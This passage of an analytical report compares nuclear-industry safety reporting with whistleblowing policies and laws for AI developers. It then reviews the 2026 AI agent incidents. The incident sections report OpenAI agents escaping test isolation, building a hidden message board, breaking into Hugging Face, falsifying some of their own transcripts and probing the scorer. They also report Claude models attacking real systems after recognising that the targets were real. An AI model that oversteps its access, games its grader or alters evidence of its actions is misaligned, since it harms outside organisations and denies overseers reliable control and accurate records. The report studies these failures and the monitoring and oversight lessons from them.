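More recently, at a public meeting in September 2025, industry representatives cited a recommendation that the NRC stop inspecting the safety-conscious work environment, since no regulation requires one (Benney, 2025, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*). The industry is correct about the regulation, but inspectors' interviews require fewer resources than any of the NRC's other tools. The agency has already moved towards the industry's position by making the subject optional in its yearly reviews.

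At the same meeting, NRC staff proposed changes to how they handle allegations. They would give low priority to concerns more than five years old and use standard templates when asking licensees about the work environment. They would also pass minor technical concerns directly to the licensee's corrective action program, without a formal investigation or reply. This last change would save time on trivial matters, but it could also send a worker's concern back to the program he had lost faith in when he went to the NRC. At Watts Bar in 2016, it would have sent some of the warnings back to the managers people were afraid of.

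## Internal safety reporting at AI developers: company rules and law

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer learns that managers released a model without running one of the tests in the company's safety framework. Nobody has misused the model. A nuclear worker in her position could write a condition report, visit the employee concerns program or call the NRC. The engineer's options depend on her employer, her job and her location.

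### Anthropic's noncompliance process

Anthropic completely rewrote its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as version 3.0 in February 2026. In version 3.4, dated 8 July, the company commits to a process for staff to report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name.

The engineer could go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. But that officer also approves releases and may have approved this one. Anthropic therefore must offer other recipients for the complaint, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If it is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

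Anthropic commits to investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document the report and the findings, and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unconfirmed ones. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public.

Anthropic's policy covers the start of a case better than the end. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but the policy doesn't require it to determine the cause, look for the same lapse in other tests, or check later that the remedy worked. Good investigators might do all this anyway, but a board member reading the quarterly update couldn't assume they had.

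Anthropic sets out the procedure in a separate document, first published in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, describes the document as covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision released internally in February 2026 added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something would be a breach. The option to ask informally is useful because the engineer may not be sure that the framework required the test, just as the planner with the blank signature line couldn't tell whether anyone had missed an inspection.

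Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures but don't judge whether the results were safe. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that must discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards departed from those it had described. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so some of them may notice a false statement or an omission.

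Since version 3.0, it has been harder to say what counts as a breach. Anthropic found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about risk. An employee can easily show that a Risk Report was late, but colleagues may reasonably disagree about whether its argument was good enough.

### OpenAI's two tracks

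OpenAI (2026) sorts reports into two kinds in its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. AI safety concerns include unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards and "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" (OpenAI's safety framework).

If OpenAI handles the engineer's report as a misconduct complaint, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some types of complaint, including retaliation, staff may contact the engineer again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

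If OpenAI treats a report as a safety concern, the Compliance team reviews it with subject experts. They ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business or policy decision that the company is handling properly, or escalate it to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

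OpenAI's reason is that safety concerns often involve good-faith disagreements and need a lot of context. This reasoning is sensible for a researcher who thinks a risk threshold is too high. It suits the skipped test less well, because whether staff ran a test is a question of fact, and the answer could get lost in a discussion of whether senior people were comfortable with the release.

The division also depends on intent, which the engineer usually can't know. Managers may have skipped the test deliberately, or each may have thought that someone else had run it. A nuclear licensee must correct the condition in both cases, and wilfulness matters mainly when the NRC chooses a penalty. At OpenAI, intent may affect whether anyone formally investigates.

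In other respects, the policy is fairly strong. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance can reply through the line without learning who they are. Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, whereas the NRC still expects that nuclear workers will normally inform the licensee. The ban on retaliation covers contractors as well as employees, although OpenAI tells contractors to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

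| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff report a breach of the framework? | Yes | Yes, normally as an AI safety concern |
| Who receives the report? | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another named recipient | Managers, Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Can they stay anonymous? | Yes | Yes |
| Who looks into it? | The company; the officer's duties include addressing reports | Compliance and subject experts; investigators if it is misconduct |
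| Does the board see it? | Quarterly updates on all reports | If Compliance escalates it |
| Does the company bar retaliation? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company publish breaches? | Optional notice of serious ones; noteworthy departures from safeguards in Risk Reports | No commitment in the policy |

A worker may not be able to enforce these company promises. AIWI says that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless the employer says so, and that most US technology companies employ people at will. It also cites research that over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. This shows that internal reporting needs legal protection too, though it doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous, since most people probably do that first.

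### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no comparable rules on breaches of their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on their safety practices, asked several of them in July 2025 whether they had a whistleblowing policy. xAI replied that it had a private policy that applied only to its own employees. That policy was still private in the institute's November survey, and Anthropic's was also private until December. Google DeepMind took part in that survey, but Meta was not among the five companies listed.

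The private policies could be better than the published ones. But an engineer considering a job at one of these companies can't compare its rules with Anthropic's, and outsiders can't check whether its board would hear about a skipped test. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies. Publishing the policies would help employees know and understand them.

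Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly listed, so US securities law also requires their boards' audit committees to provide an anonymous route for complaints about accounting. Because the rule was written for financial fraud, it would help the engineer only if the skipped test had led the company to mislead investors.

### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the old one and published four shortfalls. Anthropic describes them roughly as follows:

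- Staff finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
- They replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of how well models work on their own, although the old policy could be read as requiring a policy change first. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic began to track such gaps systematically.
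- Evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the old policy mentioned. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence, and noted this in the new policy.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That seems right for the three-day delay. The third shortfall is more worrying, because a poorly run test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the chance of a serious underestimate was low, but the same company ran the tests, found the fault and judged how much it mattered.

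Three of the four remedies changed the policy. Anthropic argued that the three-month interval had led to rushed evaluations, and a longer interval may well have produced better ones. But a nuclear licensee that missed a test interval set in its technical specifications couldn't have lengthened the interval without the NRC's approval.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic put under that standard. The company said the threats in question did not warrant such protection. The change was not a breach, and Anthropic published it, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the threat analysis or the release date mattered more.

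Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing small failures that outsiders would probably never have found. None of the other four companies appears to have released a similar list for its own framework. Companies' accounts of the 2026 agent incidents are a different kind of disclosure, since they began with something a model had done. A developer that has never reported a breach may have followed every rule, or it may not have checked. The NRC's advice about departments that report no problems also applies to such developers.

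### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the current interest in these rules began with a dispute over what people could say after leaving OpenAI. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

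That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because these protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, from Whistleblower Network News, reports that their requests included anonymous channels to the board and regulators and no retaliation against people who went public.

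OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board committee on safety (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and required them to waive their right to whistleblower payments (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI said its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the agreements might be "stifling" employees (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI published a version of its Raising Concerns Policy that October.

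Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that such terms exist. OpenAI still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Companies have good reasons to protect their secrets, but the results of a safety test could be both a trade secret and the only proof of danger. The NRC's rule, section 50.7, prohibits agreements that discourage nuclear workers from taking such evidence to the regulator. AI workers had no equivalent rule written for their industry in 2024.

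### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly closed that gap. It prohibits frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from disclosing a violation of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating if they do. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the list doesn't include journalists.

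The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its published framework. If the framework included the test that managers skipped, the engineer would be reporting a breach of state law. This partly addresses the 2024 letter's complaint that dangerous conduct was still legal.

However, the legally enforceable framework may differ from the one staff know best. Anthropic publishes a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, someone could break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy about internal use without violating SB 53.

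The law also protects fewer people than its reputation suggests. In the text published by FindLaw, a "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who runs safety tests should qualify, but a salesperson who saw an email about a skipped test probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

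California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports what looks like a violation of law, now including a violation of SB 53, to the government or a manager, so "illusion" is too strong. SB 53's narrow definition of covered employees matters most for dangers that break no law and for access to the internal channel.

SB 53 requires every large developer to provide an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least quarterly, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Google, Meta and xAI very likely fall under these duties, so their covered staff should have had such a channel since January, even if the companies never published their policies. OpenAI's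 general procedure for safety concerns promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, so OpenAI must do more for reports under SB 53.

A worker who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. This test would have suited the mechanic in the hypothetical nuclear case. If the worker wins, the court can award her legal fees.

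### What California's developers must report to the state

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the normal deadline as 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

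California's definition of a reportable incident covers death or injury from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It does not cover a skipped test. A nuclear licensee must report some breaches even if nothing goes wrong, but an AI developer in California can violate state law by breaking its own framework and have no duty to report the breach as an incident. The attorney general would probably learn of the breach only if an employee disclosed it.

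The incident reports, employee reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use that California receives under *SB 53* are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and employee reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security (Counsel Stack). Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents engineers at one developer from reading about another's mistakes, whereas nuclear staff can read other plants' licensee event reports.

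### New York, Illinois and other state proposals

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws, which all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and New York's attorney general can enforce the act. The act appears to have no whistleblower section, so workers would rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and of serious dangers to public health or safety.

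Illinois enacted SB 315 in early July 2026. It requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, as the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But SB 315 also prohibits retaliation by amending the state's Whistleblower Act, which lets workers sue.

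Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois act's whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and independent audits begin a year later. During 2027, the act will therefore protect people who report violations of it before its most important duties apply. From 2028, outside auditors will check compliance every year, which is closer to the NRC's inspections than anything in the California or New York laws.

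Two other California proposals, SB 813 and AB 1405, mainly concern outside reviewers. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and protected the auditors' staff from retaliation. Tam's November 2026 overview, *United States*, includes neither bill among its state measures, but it does mention Connecticut, which has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

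### Protection in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, with full effect from August 2026. The directive covers far more people than SB 53. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers among those covered. They can report inside the company or directly to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must normally have an internal reporting channel and give feedback within about three months.

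The directive also protects people who go to the press if they have already reported the matter and nobody acted in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. None of the US rules for AI workers goes this far.

National laws implement the directive, and national authorities and courts enforce it. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has had its own anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But European law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and a company that breaks a promise in its own framework doesn't always breach the Act. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer sells a model in Europe.

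### The federal bill

No federal law protects AI workers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to fast-track it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

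The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if that failure broke no law. As introduced, the bill would let a worker complain to the Department of Labor, as nuclear workers do under Section 211, and go to federal court if the department took too long.

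Even under a good law, retaliation would be hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and either way, other staff may become more cautious about raising concerns.

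Congress could also weaken some state rules. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would protect whistleblowers and require incident reports but override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### The rules compared

California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates to the person who used it. On paper, this goes further than the NRC, which only recommends an employee concerns program. AI law is weakest on what happens after a report arrives. SB 53 requires a company to tell the reporter what it did in response, but the company could meet that requirement without acting on the report.

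| Nuclear rule | Nearest AI rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensees must follow their procedures for safety-related work | SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published framework |
| Criterion XVI requires licensees to correct problems promptly | No legal counterpart; Anthropic promises to correct confirmed breaches of its policy |
| Licensees must find the cause of significant problems and prevent a repetition | No counterpart |
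| Most plants let anyone on site write a condition report | SB 53 guarantees a channel only to covered employees |
| The NRC recommends an employee concerns program | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel |
| The NRC recommends telling people what came of their concerns | SB 53 requires monthly updates |
| Licensees must report significant problems to appropriate levels of management | SB 53 requires quarterly reports to officers and directors |
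| Section 50.7 and Section 211 prohibit retaliation nationwide | State and EU laws; the federal bill is pending |
| Section 50.7 bars agreements that discourage safety reports | SB 53 does so for covered employees |
| Licensees report serious events, including some breaches that did no harm | Developers report critical incidents; a skipped test alone doesn't count |
| The public can read licensee event reports | No counterpart in California, where incident reports are exempt from public records law |
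| NRC inspectors read condition reports and check the repairs | No counterpart; Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| The NRC assesses allegations and can send inspectors | Partial counterparts in the California attorney general's hotline and the EU AI Office's reporting tool |
| The NRC can publicly warn a licensee about a chilled work environment | No counterpart |

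## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what was noticed, recorded and corrected

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain how their models had reached computers that should have been off limits. Their accounts are mostly about the models, but they also include dates from which readers can work out when somebody in the company first noticed a problem and how long it took anyone to act.

While OpenAI staff were trying out a new model for long tasks, the model sometimes worked around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. From April onwards, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. On 18 June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of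 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The table follows three of these cases through the steps of a corrective action file. "Not stated" means the company's own account doesn't cover the step.

| Step | OpenAI's long-task model | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Dates not stated | Internet access from 8 July, break-in from 11 to 13 July | From April |
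| First sign inside the company | During monitored use, date not stated | Late May | 23 July |
| Who recorded it | Not stated | Not stated for May; incident responders on 5 July | Nobody at the time, though transcripts existed |
| Escalation | OpenAI paused access | Security incident on 5 July; company-wide response after the alert of 19 July | Anthropic stopped all hacking tests on 23 July |
| Notice to outsiders | Public post on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Test partner and affected organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
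| Cause found | Model lost track of instructions in long sessions; controls checked one action at a time | Software flaws, training that rewarded cheating, unsolvable tasks, missing monitoring; slow response still under review in August | Misunderstanding with the test partner about internet access |
| Correction | New tests, more training, monitoring of whole sessions | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, rules for stopping runs | More monitoring, new rules for outside testers |
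| Check that it worked | Replay of some earlier situations | Replay of old records; outside stress test of the monitoring in October | Not stated in July; outside review planned in August |

### What OpenAI staff saw before the break-in

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. The agents were in training and should have been working separately. They began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of installable software, and by 26 May some of them had used the same store to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as internet access that the company had not allowed.

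OpenAI has not named the team or described what it did next. The team may have written a report, told a manager or decided the behaviour was a curiosity. This is the most important gap in the account, because eight weeks passed between the team's observation and the day OpenAI told Hugging Face what its agents had done.

The second sign came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

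On the night of 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and built a replacement. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

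According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The team in May and the responders of 27 June had both identified the board, but this fact, the most important one, did not reach the people who decided to restart. OpenAI had kept the old store's contents, so somebody could presumably have read the notes before the restart.

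The 5 July repair dealt with damaged software. That would probably have been adequate if an outside hacker had caused the damage, but OpenAI's own test had caused it, and the company restarted the test two days later. Nobody seems to have asked what the agents had been trying to do or whether they would try again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The failure to act was on 27 June, when staff understood roughly what was happening and let it continue. That problem needed a rule about when to stop, or people more willing to interrupt a test. In July, the leaders missed what their colleagues knew, and better communication would have helped.

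OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary published the same day, says they "should have".

At Davis-Besse, staff recorded boric acid for ten years without connecting the reports. At OpenAI, the unconnected signs accumulated in about six weeks, which leaves far less time for the kind of trend review nuclear plants do twice a year.

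### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

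OpenAI found the answer through an alert on 19 July about a separate attack by agents on its own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, so the companies realised that they were probably dealing with the same incident.

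OpenAI then moved quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. They later found another version still running, which the first search for other copies had missed, and shut it down on 29 July.

### A correction that stayed in one part of the company

On 20 July, the day responders made this connection, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes something close to a full corrective action cycle for its long-task model. Staff saw behaviour that the existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep track of instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it.

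Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though the company gives no figures. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model was permitted to kill on that machine. That rating seems generous, since the command did nothing only because it happened to time out.

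By 20 July limited access had been back for several weeks. OpenAI therefore knew before the Hugging Face break-in that a persistent model might look for ways out of an isolated environment. It had corrected the problem for staff who used the model in their daily work. But the hacking tests ran without the monitoring software that OpenAI already used to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal coding work.

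OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards in the tests, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can alert a person without changing what the model can do. OpenAI had found a weakness in one setting, but apparently nobody made sure that the correction was also applied in the setting where a model was instructed to break into software. A nuclear engineer would call this a failure to check the extent of condition.

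### The Medicare portal

OpenAI learned of the 18 June access to the Medicare portal in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Those dates don't show who discovered the access, what caused it, or whether OpenAI has corrected the cause and tested the correction.

They do show that at least ten days, and perhaps as many as forty, passed between discovery and notice. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic notified the organisations it had identified within three days. A company may need time to confirm what an agent did in somebody else's system, but the people who run that system can't look for damage until they know about the incident. So an early, incomplete warning is usually more useful to them than a thorough one that comes later.

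OpenAI's technical report of 26 August doesn't mention the portal, so it isn't a full list of what OpenAI's agents had done outside the company that summer. The company may not have known about the portal yet, or may have left it out because the report was about Hugging Face.

The access also happened after the internal team's observation in May and nine days before the alert of 27 June. If the agents used the same weakness, stopping the training runs in May might have prevented the access, but the dates alone can't establish a common cause.

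### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents by deliberately searching for them. Two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, staff began searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They stopped all hacking tests the same day and had found all three incidents by the next, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

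The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the company deserves credit for reporting what it could have kept to itself. But the earliest evidence had been in its files since April. The search took only about a day, and Anthropic decided to do it because of another company's embarrassment.

In all four runs against one organisation, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and then carried on. An engineer's condition report at Davis-Besse went to colleagues who had to assign it to someone, but a model's transcript isn't addressed to anyone. Even if the transcript states the problem plainly, the company doesn't learn of it until a person or a monitoring program reads it, and by 2026 there were far too many transcripts for people to read.

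The incidents resulted from an ordinary misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of the misunderstanding, they did. According to Anthropic, checking every connection before the tests began, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner.

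The company doesn't say whether any written rule required these checks, so outsiders can't tell whether somebody violated a procedure or the rules had a gap. Promising to monitor more closely is sensible in both cases but doesn't show which one occurred.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' values. This is a convincing explanation of how the models got onto the internet, but a less convincing one of the four runs in which the model recognised a real system and kept attacking it. An internal research model did stop once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic takes some encouragement from that, but warns that three uncontrolled cases don't prove much.

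On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case involving Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Checking the internet connection, the obvious remedy for the earlier incidents, would therefore not have prevented this one.

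### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Because the pause delayed OpenAI's main product, it is better evidence that the company took the incidents seriously than any statement about lessons learned.

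OpenAI is adding layers of isolation so that a single failure should no longer let an agent out. It now requires reasoning monitors on training and tests that involve tools and use models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. It is also changing how it trains models, because it found that earlier training had rewarded some of the cheating. Agents will get credit for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. That credit matters because the hacking test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

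Under the change most relevant to 27 June, responders have 30 minutes to show that one of the monitors' most severe alerts is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Had this rule applied on 27 June, the responders would have had to justify letting the test continue, rather than needing a reason to stop it. Whether that alert would have counted as severe depends on a scale that OpenAI was still developing in August.

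OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. It will specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve a restart. This suggests that the on-call staff had no clear rule to follow in June and July, and that the main fault was in the procedures. The company said in August that it was still reviewing why its staff had responded as they did. The technical causes of the incident are described over dozens of pages, but the organisational cause will remain unknown until the company publishes the result of that review.

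OpenAI ran its current monitoring on the old records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had tuned the monitor to recognise the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the 27 June alert had not led to action.

In an update of 22 October, METR reports a later, harder test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Although the monitoring did poorly, the result supports letting outsiders attack it.

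Anthropic announced its own changes on 31 August, along with its decision to resume testing. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, they include new rules for outside testers and tighter containment, and the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Its in-depth analysis of the incidents was still under way. In July, OpenAI had also restarted before it finished investigating, but Anthropic had more safeguards in place and a much better idea of what had gone wrong.

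### The OpenAI incident of 20 September

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan for corrections, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead connects the pause with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

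The recurrence is evidence that the new isolation was inadequate. In August OpenAI had written that technical controls prevented high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems. Some controls were still being installed, so the agent may have used a gap that OpenAI had not yet closed rather than bypassed a finished control. If so, OpenAI's failure was allowing the run to start before the protection was ready.

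The September response looks better than the one in July, when OpenAI patched the software and restarted the tests within two days. This time the company treated one agent's escape as a reason to doubt the arrangements for all its most capable models. This suggests that it had become more willing to stop but still could not contain its agents.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR to study the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on site at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

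OpenAI's technical report mainly describes agents searching for the answers to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents seemed mostly to be looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, which the report had played down. Many could already produce the right answers but treated them as useless because they mistakenly assumed the scorer would check how they had got them. Locking the answers away would not have removed that motive. OpenAI's shorter summary includes this explanation and notes that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

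Investigators had to consider whether the agents had altered the evidence, a problem that doesn't arise with a corroded valve in a nuclear plant. Agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR estimated that about 7% of transcripts contained some falsified material. In the cases it found, the falsifications were small and easy to spot. By 19 July agents had also gained enough control over the message board's server to alter its records, which OpenAI copied a day later. METR found no sign of successful tampering with those records but couldn't rule it out.

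There was also too much material for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators checked what they could and caught several errors, but they admit that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them.

The limits on scope matter more here. METR examined what the agents did and why. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned corrections. The earlier incidents in training were also out of scope. METR therefore could not say why nothing came of the observation in May, or whether the decision of 27 June was reasonable. The NRC's task force on Davis-Besse spent much of its report on such questions, about both the regulator and the plant.

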